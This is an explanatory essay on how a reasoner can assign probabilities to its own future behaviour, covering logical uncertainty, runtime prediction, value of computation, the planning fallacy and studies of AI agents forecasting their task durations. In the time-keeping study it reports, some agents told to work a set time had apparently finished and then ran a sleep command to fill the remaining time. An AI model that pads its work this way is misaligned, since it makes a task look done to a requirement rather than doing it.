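# How a reasoner should assign probabilities to its own future behaviour, including whether it will finish a task in time

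## What is an agent uncertain about when it predicts itself?

Self-prediction is a reasoner's forecast of its own later output, act or belief. A student who expects to hand in an essay by Friday makes one, and so does a program that displays how many minutes its calculation has left. The forecast may be a plain yes or no, but a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, is more useful for planning. A credence of 0.7 that the essay will be ready means, roughly, that the student would regard 70 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if it is. A weather forecast does not change the weather, but a reasoner that forecasts itself is part of what it forecasts. Probability theory, the theory of computation and decision theory all bear on what such a reasoner should believe.

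In this section's example, the agent is a computer program that has to build a school timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. It tries arrangements and backs out of those that fail. It has a budget of T steps, say one million, where a step is one elementary operation of the machine. The agent has a copy of its own source code and all the data about the school. Its code uses no randomness, and it receives no input after it starts. A completion claim is the statement that a given agent finishes a given task within a stated number of steps.

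The code and data determine exactly one run, and in that run the agent either has a timetable by step one million or does not. So the completion claim is already true or false before the agent takes its first step, just as a long multiplication has an answer before anyone works it out. The agent still does not know whether the claim is true.

### Coins and digits

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire that runs a known algorithm. An onlooker can be unsure of the output for two different reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see, or the onlooker may have all the information needed to determine the output but not have worked it out, as when the machine computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd.

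Doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, which thinking can't remove because someone has to look at the coin. Doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Thinking alone could remove it, and further observation of the outside world may not help. The timetable agent's uncertainty is logical. Real forecasts nearly always involve both kinds, since programs wait on networks and students catch colds. The example leaves out such events to isolate the logical uncertainty.

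Philosophers also use an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. It does not capture the difference that matters here, because a coin that has already landed unseen and an uncomputed digit of pi both count as epistemic. *It's all in your head* (2026) does give a rule for turning frequencies into credences. Suppose an observer knows only that a program outputs 1, rather than 0, in a long-run fraction f of its runs, and treats the runs as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The observer's credence that the next run gives 1 must then be f. This rule is correct for the timetable agent but does not help it. Every run on the same school is identical, so f is either 0 or 1, and the only way to find out which is to complete the run. A frequency can inform the agent only if it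 comes from other tasks, and then someone has to judge which tasks are similar enough to count.

Logical uncertainty also arises in current designs for AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers statements that a particular conditional probability, given a fixed query and fixed data, lies between two bounds. Each such statement is already true or false, and enough computation would show which. The paper still allows the predictor to assign the statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because of the "computational uncertainty" that results from limited computing resources.

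### The trouble with standard probability theory

Under the usual rules of probability, a credence of 0.7 in the completion claim is an error whatever the facts are. The argument is short. Write C for the completion claim. One rule states that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X:

Pr(X) ≤ Pr(Y) whenever X ⇒ Y.

Suppose C is true. A run of a million steps is a finite calculation, so C is a theorem of arithmetic once the code and data are written out as numbers. Any statement implies every theorem, so 1+1=2 implies C. The rule then gives Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(C), and since the left side is 1, Pr(C) is also 1. If C is false, the same reasoning applied to "not C" makes Pr(C) equal to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues argue in the same way that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of that as of 1+1=2.

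The step from 1+1=2 to a school timetable is valid even though the two are unrelated, because logical implication does not require relevance. In a less odd example, the axioms of arithmetic and the agent's code together entail the result of the run, through a chain of a million small inferences. A reasoner that is certain of the axioms and the code, and obeys the rule, must therefore be certain of the result.

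Logicians call this feature logical omniscience and trace it to Hintikka's 1962 work on the logic of knowledge. In the general form given by *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), an agent that knows a statement knows all its consequences. The usual models of knowledge have this feature because they count an agent as knowing any fact that holds in every world it considers possible. Every correct sum holds in all possible worlds, so the agent knows every correct sum. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to avoid the problem. One of them, algorithmic knowledge, counts an agent as knowing only what its own algorithm can work out. An agent with a deadline needs to assign probabilities as well as classify statements as known or not known.

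Probability theorists saw the problem early. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician Good remarked that a bettor would naturally put the chance that the millionth figure of pi is a 7 at about 1/10, but that he had to reject this judgment because Good's own theory allowed only 0 or 1. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised the problem as an objection to that theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). The same year, Ian Hacking proposed that the rule about implication should apply only once the reasoner has proved the implication.

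Good had suggested a similar repair. His original axiom gave equivalent statements equal probabilities, and his replacement does so only once "you have seen that" they are equivalent. Credences that contradict each other therefore become unreasonable only when the contradiction is found, whereas under the old axiom they had been unreasonable all along. With this change the timetable agent may hold a credence of 0.7 in C without breaking any rule, but it may also hold 0.01 or 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object to repairs of this type because they permit uncertainty before the proof but don't specify how much the reasoner should have.

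The classical defence of the strict rules is the Dutch book argument, which says that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, at 70 pence, a ticket that pays one pound if C is true. A bookmaker runs the code on another machine and finds that C is false. He sells the agent a ticket and keeps the 70 pence at no risk. Had C been true, he would have bought a ticket and gained 30 pence. His only advantage was a calculation that the agent had not done. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that the classical standard is implausibly strong, since only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet it. They require only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner without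 limit. A sequence of credences that meets this weaker standard is called a logical inductor.

### What makes a credence in C a good one

A probability of 0.7 for C can be right even if C is already true or already false. Part of what makes it right is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a reasoner is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out to be true. If the claims to which it gives 30% turn out to be true 80% of the time, its probabilities are a poor guide to action, whether the claims are about theorems or rain. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly ask that a reasoner without better information give a claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. For "the nth digit of pi is a 7", with n large and no quick way to compute the digit, that rate is about 10%.

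Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. The timetable agent makes a single claim, and a probability of 0.7 is compatible with that claim being true or false. Calibrated forecasts can also differ greatly in how useful they are. A reasoner that gives 10% to each of the ten possible values of every far digit is calibrated. A reasoner that has computed the digits and gives probability 1 to the right values is also calibrated, and its forecasts are far more useful.

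An agent that doesn't know whether a program will finish in time can still recognise some logical relations between claims about it. A run that ends within 500,000 steps also ends within a million, so the agent should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. Its credences in "finishes within T steps" and "does not finish within T steps" should add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner is approximately coherent, meaning that it respects such relations once it recognises them, well before it can evaluate the program. They also say it should avoid credences of exactly 0 or 1 on claims that it has neither proved nor refuted.

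### A decisive test that comes too late

We can settle whether an agent will finish a task within T steps by running the agent for T steps and checking whether it has finished. This procedure works for every agent, task and T, and it always ends, so logicians call the question decidable.

Without the time limit, the question becomes whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer that for every program and every input. Running a program can show that it stops but not that it never will, because a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. For particular programs a proof may still be available, and a machine with a fixed amount of memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever. But a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 states, so waiting for a repeated state is not a practical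 test. A forecast that a task will finish by a given date can be checked on that date, but a forecast that it will finish eventually may have no such date, so a forecaster might never learn how accurate forecasts of that kind were.

Simulating the agent's million steps one by one takes at least about as long as the run itself, so on the same machine the answer comes at about the deadline or later, too late to be useful. Some programs allow a shortcut, such as a loop that counts to 500,000, whose stopping point can be worked out without running it. But no shortcut works for every program, because complexity theory shows that any procedure that is right about every T-step run must, on some of those runs, take time that grows nearly as fast as T.

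The agent could use a rougher answer earlier. Suppose a clash-free timetable is worth 10 units if it is on time and nothing if it is late. The agent can instead produce a crude timetable with a few clashes, worth 6, but this takes 200,000 steps and has to start from scratch, so the agent must choose by step 800,000. If its credence that it will finish the clash-free timetable in time is p, carrying on is worth 10p on average, so it should carry on if p is above 0.6 and switch if p is below. The agent would learn the result of the decisive test only at step one million, 200,000 steps after it had to choose.

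### Four difficulties

The agent therefore needs its credence early and must form it without running itself to the end. Four things make this hard, and only the first also arises when betting on a digit of pi.

Every step that the agent uses to estimate p is one it cannot use on the timetable, so a very careful estimate can make the completion claim false. Good noted that applied mathematicians and chess players save time by assuming a theorem because it seems very likely. An agent that does the same must also decide how much thought to give the estimate, which is another forecast about reasoning. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* does not help with that decision because, as Garrabrant and colleagues say, it uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about.

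An agent's belief about what it will do can change what it does. If the agent's credence at step 800,000 is 0.5, it switches to the crude timetable and the completion claim becomes false, even if the search would have succeeded at step 900,000. Running a copy of the agent on a faster machine and reporting the result early would not solve this problem, because the copy never received that report and the agent might act differently after reading it. In the extreme case, the agent's code makes it do the opposite of whatever it predicts, so none of its predictions can be correct.

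Whether the agent finishes also depends partly on whether it chooses to carry on, and at step 800,000 it is still deciding that. It could look at its own code and try to forecast the decision as an outsider would. But its deliberation is the calculation that produces the decision, so if it waits for the forecast before deciding, there may be no decision to forecast. It is not obvious that an agent should have a credence about a choice it is still making, or that such a credence has any role in making the choice.

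Finally, the agent at step 10 has hardly begun, and by step 800,000 it will know more about which parts of the timetable are difficult and how many dead ends it has met. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that a good reasoner has self-trust, meaning that when she thinks about a hard problem, she expects her future beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones. If the agent at step 10 knew what credence it would have at step 800,000, it should adopt that credence now. But to find out for certain, it would generally have to do most of the 800,000 steps first.

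## How do past running times give a probability of finishing on time?

The timetable agent can't learn how long its run will take without completing it, but it may have a record of how long earlier timetables took. If it regards the present school as typical of the schools in that record, it can use the distribution of those running times as its credences about how long this run will take.

Write S(t) for the probability that the task takes longer than t. The probability of finishing by the deadline T is then 1 − S(T). Suppose the agent has worked for a time t and has no timetable yet. It can rule out every running time up to t, and the running times that remain had a total probability of S(t). Of this, S(t) − S(T) belongs to runs that end by the deadline. Therefore

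P(done by T given not done by t) = (S(t) − S(T)) / S(t) = 1 − S(T)/S(t).

### Silence as evidence

Suppose the machine performs 100,000 steps an hour, so the budget of a million steps lasts 10 hours. Two analysts both give the agent a 90% chance of finishing in that time, but they use different distributions for S(t), the probability that the task takes more than t hours. The first uses an exponential distribution, S(t) = 0.1^(t/10), under which an unfinished task always has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, about 21%. The second uses S(t) = 1/t for t of at least one hour. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very long runs shrinks more slowly than under any exponential. It gives a 1 in 100 chance that a run takes more than 100 hours, while the first analyst's distribution gives 1 in 10 billion.

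After 5 hours the agent still has no timetable. For the first analyst S(5) is about 0.316, so the chance of finishing in the remaining time is 1 − 0.1/0.316, or about 68%. For the second, S(5) is 0.2 and the chance is 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50%.

Under the exponential distribution, an agent that had just started with 5 hours available would also have a 68% chance of finishing on time. The fall from 90% to 68% therefore comes entirely from the lost time, and the fact that the agent hasn't finished yet is no evidence about how much work remains. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, a fresh start with 5 hours would have an 80% chance. The further fall from 80% to 50% comes from the agent not having finished yet, because a run that has already lasted 5 hours is probably one of the long ones. Under this distribution, the agent always has an even chance of needing at least as much time again as it has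 already spent.

Having no result yet is also evidence against finishing on time if the task may be impossible. Suppose the first analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent will never finish, perhaps because no clash-free timetable exists, and otherwise keeps the exponential distribution. The forecast starts at 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The probability of no result after 5 hours is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.316, about 0.453, and the probability of a result between hours 5 and 10 is 0.8 × (0.316 − 0.1), about 0.173. If 5 hours pass without a result, the forecast therefore falls to 0.173 / 0.453, about 38%, and the probability that the task is impossible rises from 20% to 44%.

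| Assumed running times | At the start | After 5 hours | After 8 hours | Fresh start with 5 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 90% | 68% | 37% | 68% |
| Heavy-tailed, 1/t | 90% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Exponential, 20% never finish | 72% | 38% | 14% | 55% |

Hour 8 is step 800,000, the agent's last chance to switch to the crude timetable. All three figures are below the 0.6 that would justify carrying on, so the analysts would all advise switching, even though they disagree about the probability.

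A search that has found nothing so far can also become more likely to succeed at the next step. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and, if it is there, is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 67%, but the probability that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%. Similarly, an agent that works through a finite list of arrangements can reasonably become less confident of finding a timetable at all while becoming more confident that the next arrangement will work.

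### Predicting the length of a hard search

A distribution of running times from all earlier schools ignores what the agent can see about this one. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, trained statistical models to predict running times from information about each problem. They studied 11 algorithms on three kinds of problem: satisfying a set of logical constraints, finding a shortest tour of cities, and optimising under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. As with timetables, two problems of the same size can take very different times to solve.

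Hutter and colleagues first describe each problem by a list of numbers, or features, such as the number of constraints and how many constraints share a variable. Some of the most general features come from probing, which means running an algorithm on the problem for a few seconds and recording its progress. The researchers then fit a model that predicts the logarithm of the running time from these features, using the logarithm because running times vary so much. On a mixed set of competition problems, the times of one solver, Minisat, varied by almost six orders of magnitude, and the better models' predictions were rarely off by more than a factor of ten.

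An error of one order of magnitude is still large for an agent with a deadline. If the model predicts 3 hours, the true time could be 18 minutes or 30 hours. The agent needs a distribution around the prediction, and some of the models supply one. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the running time follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of 3 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability of finishing within 10 hours is then about 85%. If 5 hours pass without a result, the probability of finishing by the 10-hour mark falls to about 55%. The later paper *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017) uses neural networks to predict the whole distribution.

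Records of past runs usually include some that someone stopped early. Suppose that of 20 tasks, 8 finished within 5 hours, the agent gave up on 4 at hour 5, and 6 of the other 8 finished by hour 10. Counting the abandoned tasks as failures gives a 10-hour completion rate of 70%, and counting them as finished when they stopped gives 90%. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics first developed to study lifetimes, instead counts each abandoned task as unfinished up to the hour it stopped and leaves it out after that. At hour 5, 12 of the 20 tasks were unfinished, and of the 8 that the agent continued, 2 were unfinished at hour 10. The estimated probability of missing a 10-hour deadline is therefore 12/20 × 2/8, or 15%, which gives a completion rate of 85%. Hutter and colleagues found that methods of this type improved their best model. But the calculation assumes that the abandoned tasks were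 no harder than the tasks the agent continued, which will be false if it gives up when its prospects look poor.

Searches that back out of dead ends often have heavy-tailed running times. If the agent places the first few lessons badly, it may try millions of arrangements of the rest before it reconsiders them. Restarting with a different order of choices can then help a great deal. Under the 1/t distribution, an agent with no result after 5 hours has a 50% chance if it carries on and an 80% chance if it starts again. Planning five independent two-hour attempts from the outset would have given it a chance of 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%, instead of 90%. Under the exponential distribution, restarting makes no difference.

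These gains occur only if the long runs result from bad luck in the search. If runs are long because some schools are hard to timetable whatever the order of choices, a new attempt will probably be long too. The timetable agent also uses no randomness, so a restart would repeat the same run exactly unless the agent changed its rule for choosing which lesson to place first.

### Partial results

So far the agent has observed only whether it has finished, but many algorithms produce something usable before then. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. Its performance profile describes how the quality of that answer depends on the time spent. For example, a timetable program of this type might start with a full timetable that has 40 clashes and gradually remove them. Its profile would give the average number of clashes left after each hour or, better, the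 probability of each possible number.

A profile can also include the current state of the work. Suppose that in 100 earlier runs, 50 had at most three clashes left at hour 5, and 45 of these reached zero by hour 10. Of the other 50, only 15 did. The overall completion rate is 60%, but an agent that counts its clashes at hour 5 can use 90% if it has three or fewer left and 30% if it has more. It should not assume that it will keep removing clashes at the same rate, because the last two may take longer than the first 38.

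An anytime algorithm also makes the claim about finishing on time less important. If a timetable with two clashes is nearly as useful as one with none, the agent loses little by failing to remove the last two. The agent in the main example doesn't have this advantage, because it needs a separate run to produce its crude timetable.

### When to stop and re-estimate

Updating a forecast with the formula for S takes one division, so the agent can do it as often as it likes. Probing the remaining lessons takes far longer, and some of the features that Hutter and colleagues list can take longer to compute than the problem takes to solve.

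Suppose that at step 780,000 the agent's credence that it will finish if it carries on is 0.4. Carrying on is then worth 4 units on average, against 6 for the crude timetable, so the agent should switch. But it could first spend 20,000 steps on a probe. With probability 1/4 the probe will show that the remaining lessons are easy and raise the credence to 0.85. Otherwise the credence will fall to 0.25. In the first case the agent carries on, for an average of 8.5 units, and in the second it switches, for 6. The overall average is 6.625, or 0.625 more than switching at once. If losing the probe's steps from the search reduces the 0.85 to 0.80, the average is 6.5 and the probe is still worth making. A probe that could only move the credence to 0.3 or 0.5 would be worth nothing, because the agent would switch in either case.

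The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of such choices in the early 1990s. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues to compute optimally, minus the cost of the computation. The agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value.

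The phrase "continues to compute optimally" makes the definition hard to apply, since the agent would have to plan all its later thinking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald regarded the full problem as intractable. A common substitute assumes that the agent will act immediately after the next computation, as in the calculation above. This can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the lower school and the upper school must both be easy for the credence to exceed 0.6. Probing either one alone can't change the decision, so each probe appears worthless, although it might be worth probing both.

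Deadlines also make it harder to weigh the steps a probe uses. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024), which deals with planning for robots, abandons the usual value of computation because a whole series of computations must fit within one deadline. For the timetable agent, likewise, the harm from using up a step depends on how close to the deadline the search would have finished. A probe of 20,000 steps may do almost no harm if the search would have finished with hours to spare, but may make the whole task fail if the search would have finished at step 990,000.

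### Programs picked at random

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay prove something that resembles a general law about programs, which an agent with no record of similar tasks might hope for. They consider a program of N bits, chosen as if by N coin tosses and run on a universal machine, which can run any program. They also assume a computable probability distribution over all possible running times. For any positive whole number k, one can then compute a time T such that an N-bit program still running at T has a probability below 2^(−k) of ever halting.

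The result depends mostly on the assumed distribution. The proof adds up the probability that this distribution gives to times from T onward, and every distribution gives little probability to times that are late enough. In the example that Calude and Stay construct, T only has to exceed k plus a constant that depends on the machine. With k = 10, a program that counts to a million and stops would, by this measure, have less than one chance in a thousand of ever halting once it had run for slightly more than ten steps plus that constant.

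Another of their theorems does not need the assumption. If a short program halts after exactly t steps, it is a short description of t. Most large numbers have no short description, so there are few late times at which a short program can halt. More exactly, an N-bit program still running at step 2^(2N+2c+1), where c is a constant of the machine, cannot halt at any later time that is "algorithmically random", meaning roughly that its digits can't be compressed. The fraction of times at which the program could still halt shrinks towards zero. But even for a 10-bit program, the threshold is above two million steps, twice the timetable agent's budget.

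For small programs, a much shorter running time can be enough to show that a program will never halt. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) examined all programs of up to 84 bits on one machine and proved that any still running after 100 instructions would never halt.

These figures depend on how the machine encodes programs. Calude and Stay point out that one can design a universal machine on which a single bit stands for a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. That makes the program's length, and therefore the threshold, tiny, although the mathematics is no easier. One can also design a machine that wastes an enormous number of steps for each useful one. Calude and Stay recommend "honest" machines, whose step counts are neither too high nor too low for the work done. On the machine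 they cite, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, another unsolved problem about primes, is 3,484 bits long, which puts the threshold above 10^2,000 steps.

Even on an honest machine, the theorems have little bearing on the timetable agent. Its programmers chose its code because it builds timetables, not by tossing coins, and they probably tested it on other schools. The theorems also concern whether a program ever halts, while the completion claim concerns whether a timetable exists by step one million. A programmer could guarantee that the agent halts by adding a line that stops it at that step, but this would not make a timetable any more likely.

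### Which past tasks count

Random programs are a poor comparison group for the agent, but the right one is not obvious. Suppose the agent finished on time for 90% of schools of this size and for 50% of schools with many part-time teachers. The present school belongs to both groups, and no other school in the record does. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is the main objection to everything above, because S(t) depends on the group of tasks used to estimate it.

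The reference class problem remains even if we treat the probability as a credence. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects the other leading interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) adds that the real issue is which objective considerations should constrain a credence. An agent can have a credence of 0.9 or 0.5 that it will finish on time, but it still needs a reason to prefer one.

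A narrower group is not always better either, because an agent that counts only schools exactly like this one has no data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, point out that statistical models do not avoid the problem of choosing a group, because training a model amounts to an automatic search for groups. The same objection therefore applies to the models of Hutter and colleagues, although anyone can test them on new problems.

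Roth and Tolbert themselves give the best reply. They concede that data cannot settle the probability of a single case, but argue that it can settle most disagreements between forecasters who make many predictions. Suppose two models both have good records, but on a certain set of tasks one gives 90% and the other 50%. That set is itself a reference class, so we can check what fraction of its tasks finish on time. Whatever the fraction, at least one model must be wrong by 20 percentage points or more. If 60% finish on time, the first model is 30 points too high on that set, and lowering its forecasts there makes it more accurate. We can then repeat the check on the next set where the models disagree.

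Each correction reduces the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 for a task that finishes on time, 0 for one that doesn't). The score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end, and when it does the models nearly agree on nearly all tasks. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the models start with a score of at most 0.1. The procedure needs roughly 800 rounds and up to 34,000 data points to bring their forecasts within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence.

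A company whose program makes timetables for thousands of schools could collect that many results, but a single agent with a few dozen past tasks could not. Even with enough data, the present school might be among the 5% of cases where the models still disagree. The data must also come from the same mix of tasks that the agent will face, so a change in its code or its customers weakens the guarantee. The agent can still calculate its credence from each plausible group and compare the results with its threshold of 0.6. If the groups give 0.9 and 0.7, it should carry on, because both are above the threshold. If they give 0.9 and 0.5, its decision depends on which schools it judges to be similar to this one, and it cannot determine that from the record alone.

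## How well do people and AI agents forecast their own work?

People usually judge when they will finish a job without first working out a distribution of running times, and an AI agent does the same when a user asks how long a task will take. Researchers have compared such judgments with what happened, and the results depend on what they measured. A duration forecast is an estimate of how long the forecaster will work before stopping. A success forecast is a probability that the finished work will be correct. Time-keeping is the ability to work for a length of time that someone else has set, which is a skill rather than a forecast. The completion claim involves both duration and success, because the timetable agent has to stop by step one million with a timetable that has no clashes.

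### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked them to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would hand in their thesis. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

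On average, the students predicted they would finish their theses in 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished within the time they had predicted. The averages leave out four students who still had no thesis two semesters after the survey, so they probably understate the delay. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met them. The worst-case predictions were no more accurate than the ordinary ones, missing by an average of 23.2 days compared with 22.6.

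The predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to need longer generally did. Anyone who knew these results could have removed the average bias by multiplying each prediction by 1.6. People often know that they need such a correction. In a separate classroom survey, students told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected.

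Buehler and colleagues argue that people don't use this knowledge because they predict by imagining how they will do the task. When students thought aloud, they talked mainly about their plans, not about similar past work. They also blamed earlier delays on outside causes that need not recur. For example, someone who didn't finish their work one weekend because relatives came to stay can still expect to finish it on a weekend without visitors. Past projects may also seem too different from the present one to compare (the reference class problem). In a further experiment, the optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect relevant past experience with their prediction. People who predicted when somebody else would finish used past experience more, and they overestimated the time.

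Later studies have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on whether people predict better if they plan backwards from the goal. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One proposed explanation is that people give optimistic dates to make a good impression. *Planning Fallacy*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes a second-hand account of an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no bias. The thesis study can't rule out this explanation because the students gave their dates to an interviewer.

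People may instead judge the amount of work fairly well but put it off. In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008) treat the fallacy as two separate problems, underestimating the time needed and leaving most of the work to the end. The students in the classroom survey reported finishing 73% of their projects on the day of the deadline. These explanations can all be partly true. In a look back at the research for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Buehler recommends a 2010 review of the fallacy's "cognitive, motivational, and social origins".

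### How long AI agents expect to take

AI agents work without breaks, and their forecasting errors mostly run in the opposite direction from people's. The agents in recent studies are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. Each runs inside a harness, software that lets the model run commands and edit files. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. They collected 222 tasks from 18 existing test suites, ranging from exam questions to programming and research projects. In one session they asked the agent how many minutes a task would take it, and in another they gave it the task with no time limit and measured how long it worked.

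| Agent | Median forecast | Median time taken | Forecasts too high | Average overestimate | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 times | 3.8 times |

The last two columns measure different errors. An agent that forecasts one task at three times its actual length and another at a third of it has no average overestimate, but it typically misses by a factor of three. Fable 5.1 is close to this pattern. Sol's forecasts are too long by a fairly constant factor. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line to the logarithms of Sol's forecast and actual times and found a slope of 0.89. A slope of 1 would mean that forecasts grow in proportion to actual times. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would therefore remove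 most of the bias. Scaling Fable 5.1's forecasts by a constant wouldn't help much, because its errors go in both directions.

A forecaster can also look accurate by luck. In a preliminary study with older models, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to estimate how long they would take to rebuild programs from compiled copies and documentation, and then to rebuild them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close. But Opus 4.8 was little better at adjusting its forecasts to individual programs. On its runs of under 25 minutes, its forecasts were too long by the same factor as GPT-5.5's.

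Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found larger errors in models older than the three in the table. The main experiment used 68 tasks that each took a model 1 to 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. On six longer tasks with tools, forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10. The smaller errors in AgentTime don't prove that agents have become better forecasters, because the tasks and harnesses changed along with the models. A sixfold overestimate also matters less for a five-second task than for a five-hour one.

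Garikaparthi argues that the models give durations typical of human work because they cannot observe their own speed. The same 200 tokens (word fragments) of code may take 4 seconds to generate on one machine and 20 on another, and the model cannot tell from the text it reads which machine it is running on. This part of the uncertainty is empirical, and the timetable agent avoids it by counting steps instead of seconds. However, when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5 and Sol gave estimates three to four times longer than they gave for themselves, so the models do not simply repeat human times.

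Agents estimate how long a run takes much more accurately after it has finished than before it starts, provided they can see timestamps. Sol's estimates of how long it had worked were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with timestamps, and by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues. An agent with a clock could therefore keep the record of running times that a statistical forecast needs.

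### Keeping to a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how well AI agents keep time by telling them to work on a task for a full specified number of minutes or hours. Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, compared with a factor of 2.9 when it forecast how long it would run without a set time.

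These results are compatible because an agent can meet a requested time without knowing how long the task needs, by watching the clock and filling the remaining time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had used tools and stopped on time. In 11 it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end, in 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then issued a command to sleep. The timetable agent can't make its completion claim true this way, because waiting until step one million does not produce a timetable.

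Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, it worked 1.9 times longer, while Astra worked 12.1 times longer. Most of this gap remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's harness, so it comes mainly from the models. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent got the same score when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest.

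### Calibration and discrimination

Success forecasts can be poorly calibrated, or they can fail to discriminate between successes and failures. Suppose an agent that makes school timetables would finish 7 of 10 schools on time and forecasts 0.7 for each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help it choose between schools. A second agent forecasts 0.99 for the 7 schools it will finish on time and 0.9 for the 3 it won't. Its forecasts are 26 percentage points too high on average, but they discriminate perfectly, because every success has a higher forecast than every failure.

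Discrimination has practical value even when calibration is poor. Suppose each timetable finished on time earns 10 units, and each agent carries on whenever its forecast is above 0.6. Both agents then carry on with all ten schools and earn 70 units. Someone who knows the second agent's record can raise its cut-off to 0.95. That agent then switches to the crude timetable, worth 6 units, for each of the 3 hopeless schools and earns 88 units, a total the first agent can't reach with any cut-off.

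The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we pick one success and one failure at random, AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. The first agent scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second scores 1.

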